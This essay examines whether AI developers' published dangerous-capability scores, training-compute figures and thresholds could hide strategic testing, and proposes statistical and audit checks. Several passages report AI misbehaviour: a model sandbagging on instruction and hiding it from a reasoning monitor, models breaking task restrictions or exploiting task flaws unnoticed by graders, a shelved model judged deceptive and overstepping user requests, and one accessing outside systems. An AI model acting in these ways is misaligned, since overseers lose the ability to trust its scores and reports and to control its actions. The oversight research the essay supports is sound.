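A non-rejection is more reassuring when the test is more likely to detect dishonest reporting. Suppose an analyst thinks a collection of trials is equally likely to be all honest or all dishonest, where a dishonest trial reports its most significant outcome. In round figures from the medical simulation, the projection test rejects 75 per cent of dishonest collections and 3 per cent of honest ones. A rejection would raise the probability of dishonesty from 50 to 96 per cent, and a non-rejection would lower it to about 20 per cent.

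If the density discontinuity test did not reject, the probability would stay at about 50 per cent, because the test rejects honest collections about as often as dishonest ones. The same is true of every test, including Faridani's, if honest reporting could fully explain the pattern that the suspected practice produces. The analyst then needs information from outside the distribution, such as the list of code-named models that Singh and colleagues compiled.

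## AI developers' capability tests and their published thresholds

Nobody outside an AI company has a complete list of the capability tests it runs. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and some contain far more than others. Google DeepMind compares its results with what it calls alert thresholds, but it withheld many of the results from its overview of the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published long lists of thresholds and scores.

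Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, is especially useful here because several scores landed very close to their thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, in numbered steps called AI Safety Levels. Opus 4.5 came out under level 3, and the tests had to show whether it had reached either of two higher capability thresholds:

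- CBRN-4 means substantially helping a moderately resourced state to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- AI R&D-4 means being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

Most of Anthropic's tests have a rule-out threshold, and when a model crosses one, the company has to look at other evidence. One internal team writes a report on the results, a second team criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

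| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (best of five attempts) | 50% to rule out, 80% to rule in | 84.5% and 91.2% | Yes |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% (average expert) | 47.7% | Yes |
| Creative biology questions | 14% (biology PhDs) | 52.4% | Yes |
| Bioinformatics | 62.3% (human experts) | 73.2% | Yes |
| Computational biology | A separate threshold for each of six tasks | – | On three of six |
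| Virology trial: score compared with control group | More than 2× | 1.97× | No |
| Virology trial: critical failures | Fewer than 4.5 of 18 | 5.8 | No |
| Hard software problems | More than 50% of 45 | 21 solved (47%) | No |
| AI research suite 1: speeding up low-level code | 100× | 252× (best run) | Yes |
| Suite 1: forecasting error, easy version | 5.8 or lower | 5.66 | Yes |
| Suite 1: forecasting error, hard version | 5.3 or lower | 5.71 | No |
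| Suite 1: improving a weaker model's play in a text game | 0.9 | 0.975 (best run) | By the best run, not the average |
| Suite 1: speeding up language model training | 4× | 16.5× | Yes |
| Suite 1: training a four-legged robot in simulation | 12 | 19.5 and 19.2 | Yes |
| Suite 1: writing a compiler | 90% of tests | 93.7% basic, 69.4% complex | On basic tests only |
| AI research suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.604 | Yes |
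| Staff survey: can it replace a junior researcher? | Half say yes | 0 of 18 | No |
| Staff survey: median productivity | 3× | 2× | No |

Anthropic concluded that the model had reached neither capability threshold and kept the level 3 safeguards. The two virology tests at the top of the table concerned level 3, which already applied, so crossing their thresholds did not require the company to add safeguards. Anthropic's written account gives no margins of error for the close results.

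The summary of the biology results is slightly more favorable to the model than the detailed results. It states that Opus 4.5 stayed below the rule-out threshold for the computational biology tasks, but the model crossed the threshold on three of the six. Earlier models had already crossed it on the same three tasks.

### The virology trial: 1.97 against 2

The closest result in biology came from an experiment in which PhD-level experts had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group could use the model, while a control group had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme.

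Anthropic registered two thresholds in advance. It would treat the result as an important sign of rising capability if the assisted group scored more than twice as high as the control group or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Two earlier models had been through similar trials.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
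| Ratio to control group | 1.32× | 1.82× | 1.97× |
| Critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

A ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. The assisted group would have needed an average of 0.678 to double that, 0.01 more than it got. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. For example, if each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.3, ten times the distance to the threshold. A repeat of the trial would then be almost as likely to give a ratio above 2 as below it.

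The design of the trial also affected the ratio. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group did better than the earlier one. Anthropic therefore compared each assisted group with the control group from its own trial. Using the old control group would have given a ratio of about 2.4, but that figure would have included the benefit of the two extra days.

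Even with the right control group, a longer trial can lower the ratio by raising the control group's scores. If the highest possible score is 1, the ratio can reach just under 3 when the control group averages 0.339, compared with about 3.7 when it averages 0.274, as in the Opus 4 trial. A developer who wanted a low ratio could therefore give everyone more time. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic chose four days for that reason, and registering the thresholds beforehand at least prevented it from moving them after seeing the scores.

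The number of critical failures was not close to its threshold. Anthropic also calls both thresholds highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. But it wrote that the CBRN-4 rule-out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like", partly because the company knew too little about what state weapons programmes lack. A biosecurity expert who questioned the model over two days also judged some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models.

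### The AI research tests: 0.604 against 0.6

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 crossed most of the thresholds for AI research. In the first suite of tests, the model has to improve pieces of machine-learning code. Anthropic concluded that this suite was no longer useful for ruling anything out. The second suite consists of small research projects based on the company's own work, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on it, just over the threshold of 0.6.

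A developer determined to stay below 0.6 could have done so without falsifying anything. The score is a weighted average, and Anthropic sets the weights according to how good each task is and how well it covers important research skills. If the model had scored 0.8 on one task and 0.5 on another, moving 2 percentage points of weight from the first to the second would have lowered the average from 0.604 to 0.598. Few readers would have questioned the new weights. Anthropic published 0.604, which is evidence against strategic testing, though only for this test.

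Anthropic dropped two versions of the code-speeding test on which recent models had very high scores. Both versions restricted which changes the model could make. The software that ran the test kept prompting the model to look for more improvements, which often led it to break the restrictions, and the automatic grader didn't detect the violations. Removing high scores favours the company, but here it didn't change the outcome, because the model also crossed the threshold on the version Anthropic kept.

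Because the benchmarks were nearly saturated, the company relied partly on a survey to decide whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Eighteen technical employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool, spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. None thought it could fully automate a junior researcher's job, although two described it as a near-complete replacement, with significant reservations. The median participant reported a 100 per cent gain in productivity.

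The survey's threshold was very permissive. Opus 4.5 would have stayed below it even if eight of the 18 participants had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, as long as the median productivity gain was also low enough. Eight such answers from expert users would be a reason to worry that it could. The participants also worked for Anthropic, which described the survey as a new evaluation whose thresholds were likely to change. Replacing a test that the model has just failed with a more lenient one is a form of choosing among analyses. However, the capability threshold always referred to a whole job, and the benchmarks contain only short tasks, so asking people who do the job was a sensible next step.

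An AI safety researcher outside the company criticised the evidence on these grounds, and also because the biology verdict depended heavily on a trial whose result was extremely close to the threshold. The researcher still agreed with Anthropic that the model was very probably below all the capability thresholds, largely because of outside tests and the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a sudden leap from earlier models. The researcher would have been much less sure based on the system card alone.

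Anthropic also had less reason than one might expect to aim for results below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it required level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the model was sufficiently well aligned or monitored. The company announced that it would write such an argument for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

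### The highest score from several snapshots

Training produces a series of snapshots, versions of the model saved at different points, so a developer has many chances to test it. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 that had been through safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the final release candidate. It also ran each test involving long chains of actions several times per snapshot.

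In its automated tests for biological risks, Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot of the model achieved, although testing several snapshots would have made it easy to publish only the lowest. If five snapshots are equally capable, the highest of their scores is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, and the lowest is too low by the same amount. Reporting the highest score therefore makes a model more likely to exceed the threshold and fail. The snapshots probably did differ somewhat in capability, since some did better in biology and others in computer security or autonomous work.

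The virology trial was an exception because trials with people take too long to repeat for every snapshot. Anthropic used one early helpful-only version, which had done about as well as the released model on the automated tests. The ratio of 1.97 is therefore a single result, without the upward bias of the other biology scores.

Neither this card nor OpenAI's account of the biology tests on its GPT-6 Astra model shows a developer rerunning a test to stay below a threshold. That is weak evidence of good conduct, because the developers wrote both documents and were unlikely to disclose the practice. Anthropic doesn't list every run of every snapshot, so readers can't check how it applied its own rule.

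### Why steady progress produces near misses

A result just below a threshold looks suspicious, but a series of improving models will often produce one. Suppose each new model scores d points higher than the last, and the threshold stays where it is. The last model to stay below it must lie within d points of it. If the threshold could fall anywhere between two successive scores with equal probability, the chance that this model comes within a smaller distance w is

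P(near miss) = w / d

In the virology trials, the ratio rose from 1.32 to 1.97 over two steps, or about 0.33 per step. The chance that one of the models would land within 0.03 of the threshold on the passing side was therefore about 9 per cent. With steps of 0.15, like the last one, the chance would have been 20 per cent. Developers who release models more often take smaller steps, so their last model below a threshold will tend to be closer to it.

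A system card also contains many thresholds. If ten unrelated tests each have a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the chance of at least one near miss is 65 per cent. A reader who picks out the closest result in the whole card will usually find one that looks remarkable.

If capabilities improve steadily, scores should narrowly cross a threshold about as often as they narrowly miss it. Eight of the Opus 4.5 scores in the table lie within a tenth of their threshold. Three of them did not cross it (the virology ratio, the hard software problems and the hard version of the forecasting task), and five did, including the second AI research suite. This shows no surplus of near misses, but it is a very crude caliper test, since all the scores come from one model and a tenth of a forecasting error isn't comparable to a tenth of a virology score. It also couldn't detect whether a company had adjusted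 only the one result that mattered most.

Wider bands would be misleading even with far more data, because developers stop using tests that their models have outgrown. If scores rise by 0.1 per model and the developer drops the test after the first crossing, a band of 0.3 on each side of the threshold will contain three passing results below it and only one result above. Three-quarters of the results pass, even though the developer tested honestly. With bands narrower than 0.1, the two sides are equally likely to contain a result.

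### OpenAI's biology thresholds

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives what the company calls an indicative threshold for each biology test.

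The tests for High contain questions that the model may refuse to answer. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. For some of the Critical tests, the second score comes from a helpful-only version of the model.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Second score | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | Yes |
| High: errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | No |
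| High: hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | Only on the second score |
| High: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | Yes |
| Critical: packaging of virus shells | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | No |
| Critical: effects of protein mutations | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | No |
| Critical: coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | No |
| Critical: evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | No |
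| Retired: protein binding | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |
| Retired: DNA design | 90% | 11.3% | – | No |

GPT-6 Astra's result on the test of hands-on knowledge depends on how refusals and partial answers are counted. The model answered 38 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly (63 per cent), well below the threshold of 80 per cent, and refused or only partly answered another 16. Counting those 16 as successes raises the total to 54, or 90 per cent. A developer seeking a low score could have published the first figure. OpenAI used the second and treated the model as High, although earlier models had already crossed the same threshold, as with Anthropic's level 3.

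One of these tests also had something close to a backcheck. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, provided the virology questions and ran its own test on a pre-release version of the model. The model answered 57.8 per cent correctly, excluding questions it refused. OpenAI's two figures imply that in its own test the model refused about 7 per cent of the questions and answered about 60 per cent of the rest correctly, so the two results are only about 2 points apart. However, SecureBio relied on OpenAI for access to the model, and SecureBio's figures appear in OpenAI's card.

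New safeguards would have been at stake at the Critical level, where no score was suspiciously close to its threshold. The closest was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as the previous model's 0.529. However, three of the four current Critical tests were new. OpenAI calls their thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In describing the tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether it set the thresholds before it saw the model's scores. A developer that can still choose a threshold can set it well above the model's score, which would leave no bunching and no need to adjust the score.

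A model could also lower its own score by deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. OpenAI then told it to hide the sandbagging as well, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. The previous model had been caught nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect sandbagging if a model tried to hide it.

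### From scores to judgement

OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its higher threshold for computer security, Critical, which has no numerical score. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the definition, citing benchmarks and the work of experts who had watched it break into a hardened browser and operating system.

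The benchmarks alone would not have been conclusive. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The model again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

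The decision led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first it limited access to the most advanced security features to a small group of testers. Together with the crossed thresholds at Anthropic, this counts against the idea that developers always arrange to stay below their thresholds, though it doesn't rule out selective behaviour elsewhere. Developers also have a commercial reason to show that a model can find security flaws, because customers will pay for that ability, whereas companies don't advertise a model's skill with viruses.

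Anthropic's verdicts have moved in the same direction. It had no formal threshold for computer security even for Opus 4.5, because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe on the scale its policy covers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in a review that the staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had 16 participants. Mowshowitz agreed with releasing that model under level 3, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process behind the decision "is breaking down".

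By July 2026, Anthropic was relying heavily on comparison with an earlier model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. This resembles the least demanding kind of assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The approach is reasonable if the judgment about Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in that judgment carries over to Opus 5.

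In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a security test. It may be a mistake to combine results from the old and new frameworks in one histogram.

A developer's judgement of what a model can do may well be more accurate than a score on a saturated benchmark, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Detecting bunching requires a score for each model and a fixed threshold, and a statement such as "we do not think the model could do this job" provides neither. A company that wanted to avoid a restriction could give more weight to the reassuring evidence, and the distribution of scores would not show it.

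### The model that OpenAI shelved

System cards normally accompany released models, and developers don't release everything they train. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the plan after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*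 (2026).

Safety tests are meant to lead developers to shelve dangerous models, but this makes the released models a selected sample. If developers shelve some of the models that cross a capability test's threshold, the number of published scores will drop abruptly at the threshold without bunching just below it, as happens when drug companies withhold failed trials. This pattern can appear even if nobody reran a test or misreported a score.

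The effect on capability scores would be less direct in this case because GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on its behavior, not its capabilities. Dropping it would distort the distribution of biology scores, for instance, only if deceptive models tend to be better or worse at biology than others. The public knows about this model because the Wall Street Journal reported the decision and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Developers may have dropped other models that outsiders never heard of.

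## What a check on AI developers would need

A caliper test of AI developers would compare the number of scores that narrowly pass with the number that narrowly fail, as Gerber and Malhotra did for political science journals. The raw scores can't go into one histogram, because some tests count right answers, some measure how much faster a model makes a piece of code, and others compare people working with and without the model. Dividing each score's distance from its threshold by its standard error puts them all on one scale:

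d = (threshold − score) / standard error

In a test of a dangerous capability, a positive d means the score is below the threshold, on the passing side. On the test with 48 questions and a threshold of 60 per cent, a model with 28 right answers has a d of 0.24, and one with 29 has a d of −0.06. The standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the threshold and n is the number of questions. Calculating it at the threshold, instead of at each model's own score, gives every model that takes the test the same scale.

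The analyst then pools the results of many tests and developers and counts those within, say, half a standard error on either side of the threshold. Even bands this narrow can mislead. If every model's true score were one standard error below the threshold, 62 per cent of honest results in the bands would pass. If the true scores were spread around that point with a standard deviation of three standard errors, only 51 per cent would.

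Nobody knows the true scores, so the analyst needs a control group of results for which crossing the threshold has no consequences. One source is tests whose thresholds earlier models have already crossed, since the stricter safeguards apply anyway. Another is an arbitrary line, such as 50 per cent on a general coding test. Developers want high scores on such a test, but have little reason to care whether a model gets 49 or 51 per cent. Steady progress and the retirement of old tests should affect the control group and the results that determine safeguards in roughly the same way. If 65 per cent of results near the threshold pass where safeguards are at stake and 50 per cent pass elsewhere, the difference needs another explanation.

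### How many results are enough?

If 20 results fall in the bands, at least 15 must pass for the analyst to reject an even split at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. An even split would produce 15 or more passes about 2 per cent of the time, and 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time.

Suppose strategic testing has raised the true passing share to 65 per cent. Developers could have done that by turning 30 per cent of their narrow failures into narrow passes, or by withholding 46 per cent of them. Twenty results would then include at least 15 passes only about a quarter of the time. The number of results needed to detect a true share p with 80 per cent power is approximately

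n = [1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.65 this gives 67. A control group makes the check fairer but also more demanding, because chance affects both shares.

| True passing share | Chance of detection with 20 results | Results needed for 80% power | Results needed in each group, with a control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 617 | 1,233 |
| 60% | 13% | 153 | 306 |
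| 65% | 25% | 67 | 134 |
| 70% | 42% | 37 | 74 |

The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra together list about 30 results with numerical thresholds. Only eight, all for Opus 4.5, are within a tenth of their threshold, a range that roughly substitutes for the half-standard-error band. At that average of four close results per card, an analyst would need about 17 cards to collect 67 and 34 to collect 134. Few cards contain as many numerical thresholds as these two.

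### Related results and individual developers

These figures treat every result as independent. But the same staff usually choose the elicitation for all of a model's tests, and successive models often answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores. If each card contributes m results with a correlation of ρ, the analyst needs more results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

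With four results per card and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The 67 results become about 127, from 32 cards.

Pooling also hides a single dishonest developer. Suppose 12 developers contribute equally, and one of them always turns a narrow failure into a narrow pass. The pooled passing share rises only from 50 to 54 per cent, and detecting that takes nearly 900 results. Testing each developer separately requires fewer results if the cheating is this consistent. An honest developer with five narrow results would pass all five by luck only 3 per cent of the time. Among 12 honest developers, though, the chance that at least one does so is 32 per cent. Requiring eight passes out of eight would keep the overall risk of a false accusation below 5 per cent, but a developer might take years to produce eight narrow results.

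### Scores that move in steps

Short tests create a different problem because the bands on either side of the threshold can contain unequal numbers of possible scores. With 48 questions and a threshold of 60 per cent, the half-standard-error band on the passing side contains only one possible score, 28 right answers, while the band on the failing side contains two, 29 and 30. If those scores were equally common, only a third of honest results in the bands would pass. With a threshold of 65 per cent, the passing band contains 30 and 31 right answers and the failing band only 32. Two-thirds of honest results in the bands would then pass, about the same share as in the example of strategic testing.

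An analyst can avoid this by comparing the same number of possible scores on each side, such as 27 and 28 with 29 and 30. Averaging several runs also makes the gaps between possible scores smaller, as long as the developer reports all the runs. Some of the most important tests have very few possible scores. In a survey of 18 staff members, for example, one answer moves the result by more than 5 percentage points.

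### Thresholds without numbers

Many capability thresholds can't be used in the calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria in 2025, with overall scores ranging from 8 to 34 per cent and a median of 18. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several developers also judged risk relative to their competitors' models, so the threshold could move whenever a competitor released a new one.

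California's SB 53 may encourage large developers to keep their thresholds vague. It requires them to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those policies, and a precise threshold is easier to violate than a vague one.

The analyst should also leave out any numerical threshold that wasn't publicly recorded before the test, since the developer may have chosen it to suit the score. That would shrink an already small sample. Revisions to commitments cause a similar problem. The 2025 ratings found that some commitments had weakened over time without a change log or a justification, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

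### Developers who keep their distance

Developers who knew about the check could avoid the bands. A developer who can lower a score by half a standard error, by stopping work on the prompts early, can probably lower it by a whole one. Suppose developers again rescue 30 per cent of their narrow failures but move them well clear of the threshold. Of every 100 results that would have fallen in the bands, 50 narrow passes and 35 narrow failures remain. The passing share is then 59 per cent instead of 65, and detecting the excess of passes takes almost 200 results instead of 67.

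If developers also lowered 30 per cent of their narrow passes to be safe, 35 results would remain on each side of the threshold and the check would find nothing. Gujarat's auditors could have hidden their false readings just as easily. Results published before anyone announces a check are the most useful, because developers had no reason to disguise them.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids some of these problems. The legal thresholds are fixed numbers, developers know them in advance, and the same measure applies to every model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. In the United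 States, SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did rules that the Biden administration issued shortly before leaving office. The passing side is below the threshold, as it is in tests for dangerous capabilities.

There are also more models to count, but still few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10²⁵ operations and 2 above 10²⁶. If the 28 in between were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five would have used between 1 and 1.5 times 10²⁵. If there were five more in an equally wide band below the 10²⁵ threshold, nine of the ten would have to be on the same side of it before an analyst could reject an even split.

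The number of models above the threshold should grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But the models will spread out as the largest training runs grow. If 200 models covered a hundredfold range above the threshold, only about 18 would be within a factor of 1.5 of it. If the same number fell just below the threshold, the two bands together would hold about 35 results, roughly half the 67 needed.

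### Why models might really stop short of the threshold

Training compute figures could bunch near a threshold even if every developer reported accurately. Developers can reduce a model's training compute while keeping or even improving its capabilities, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A company that cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to 0.9 × 10²⁵ to avoid the paperwork would still report a true figure. Budgets and cluster sizes could also lead several developers to similar figures, regardless of the law.

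It can be hard to tell whether a developer limited a model's compute to stay under a legal threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company's statement that in many cases they used "considerably less". A developer trying only to stay under the threshold would have little reason to stop so far below it. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms, which would keep compute down regardless of the law.

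Anthropic has also argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This is further evidence that the company wasn't trying to escape the rules, but it doesn't show how anyone chose the size of a particular training run.

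A change in the threshold would allow a better test. If legislators moved it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, models planned afterwards should start to bunch below the new figure, and any bunching below the old one should fade. Better algorithms or cheaper chips would not produce that pattern, so it would show that developers were responding to the law. The analyst would still have to find out whether developers had changed the training or only how they counted the compute.

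### Why outside estimates are too rough

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so analysts estimate it, often by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the developer achieved. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 38 per cent, the total falls below the threshold, to 0.98 × 10²⁵. Outsiders seldom know any of these figures that precisely.

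Errors of this kind can hide bunching almost completely. Suppose many developers deliberately stop at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and outside estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. About 23 per cent of the estimates would fall in the band just below the threshold, between 0.67 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵, and 21 per cent in the band just above it. A histogram of the estimates would look almost smooth, even though all these developers had responded to the threshold.

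The errors can also be biased in one direction. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov halved the assumed amount of hardware and switched to a number format in which chips perform about half as many operations per second. Together these changes lower the guess to roughly 0.75 × 10²⁶, below the threshold.

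Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which computation to count. Erben and colleagues write that the EU's phrase "cumulative amount of computation" needs clarification, for example when a developer trains a model on text that another model generated. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Until the rule is clear, a developer slightly over the threshold could choose among analyses, leaving out a borderline item to report a figure slightly under the threshold.

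Regulators could collect data that are better than outsiders' estimates. A bunching test needs data from both sides of the threshold, but notifications cover only models above it. A rule requiring developers to report confidential figures for every model above, say, a third of the threshold would provide the missing data. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help verify these figures without seeing the models.

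### Checks that don't need a histogram

For capability tests, other kinds of evidence would reveal more than the distribution of published scores.

| Remedy | What it could catch | What it could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run logs | Retesting after failure, best-of-many reporting, added questions, withheld runs | Runs kept off the log | Giving confidential records to someone able to interpret them |
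| Test plans fixed in advance | Thresholds, weights or sample sizes changed after the scores are known | Lenient thresholds and weak elicitation written into the plan | Less freedom to adapt to an unexpected model |
| Reporting standards | Missing information about runs, elicitation and uncertainty | False statements | Staff time for each test |
| Independent reruns of a random sample | Invented scores, lucky runs and, with a separate setup, weak elicitation | A model that underperforms in both tests | Secure access, skilled evaluators and time before release |
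| Decisions based on more than one threshold | Nothing directly, but landing just below a threshold brings less reward | Misleading evidence of other kinds | Less predictable decisions |

A complete log would record every run of every snapshot, including those the developer abandoned. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists much of what each entry should contain. It recommends that outside evaluators report the number of attempts and retries, the time and cost, the safeguards in place, and the harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). Evaluation software can record most of this automatically, so the main expense would be protecting and reading the log.

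These details can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute in which performance improved by up to 59 per cent when the budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Scores were still rising at the larger budget. If a model scored 0.45 with the small budget, a 59 per cent improvement would raise its score to about 0.72, well over a threshold of 0.60. If a log showed only small budgets, readers would know that the score was a minimum, though this would not prove bad faith.

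Logs are only useful if they are complete. A developer could run unofficial tests first and start logging only once it knew which setup gave a low score. An auditor could look for such runs by comparing the log with the developer's records of computer use, although a short question-and-answer test might use too little computing power to stand out.

### Plans and reporting standards

A plan published before testing would fix the threshold, the questions, the number of runs, the budget and the method of combining scores. It should also fix the rules for discarding results. METR's test of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI describes, shows how much can depend on those rules. The test estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Reviewers found that the model had gained some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks, and excluding these reduced the estimate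 from about 13 hours to about 6.

METR had good reason to exclude them. But if the threshold had been 10 hours, the correction would have turned a failure into a pass. A developer doing its own testing might look harder for such flaws after a failure than after a pass. A registered plan could require the same review whatever the score. As in drug trials, registration would help most if someone checked that the developer had kept to the plan.

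Reporting standards take less effort. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues comes with a three-page template. Developers who follow the standard report, among other things, the number of questions and runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation methods. They also state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. They can give sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

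STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a weak test. A developer could also lie about the number of runs, though a false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse than an omission. However, STREAM would supply the standard errors and dated thresholds that a bunching check needs.

### Independent reruns

Reruns can detect best-of-many reporting even when it cannot be seen in the distribution of reported scores and the scores are not near a threshold. If developers published the lowest of five independent runs, an evaluator who reran each test once would get scores 1.16 standard errors higher on average. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent power would take about nine reruns if every developer did this, and about 100 if three in ten did.

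The evaluator should choose the tests at random and after the developer has committed to its scores, as with the backchecks in Gujarat. Using the developer's own setup would catch invented numbers and lucky runs, but would reproduce any weakness in the elicitation. With a different setup, an outsider who doesn't know the model well may get an even lower score and wrongly confirm the developer's result. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding tool. That advice is useful, but it leaves the evaluators partly dependent on the company they are checking.

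Access to evidence is the larger difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that competitors would not see it. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not examine the evidence.

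Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They describe four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

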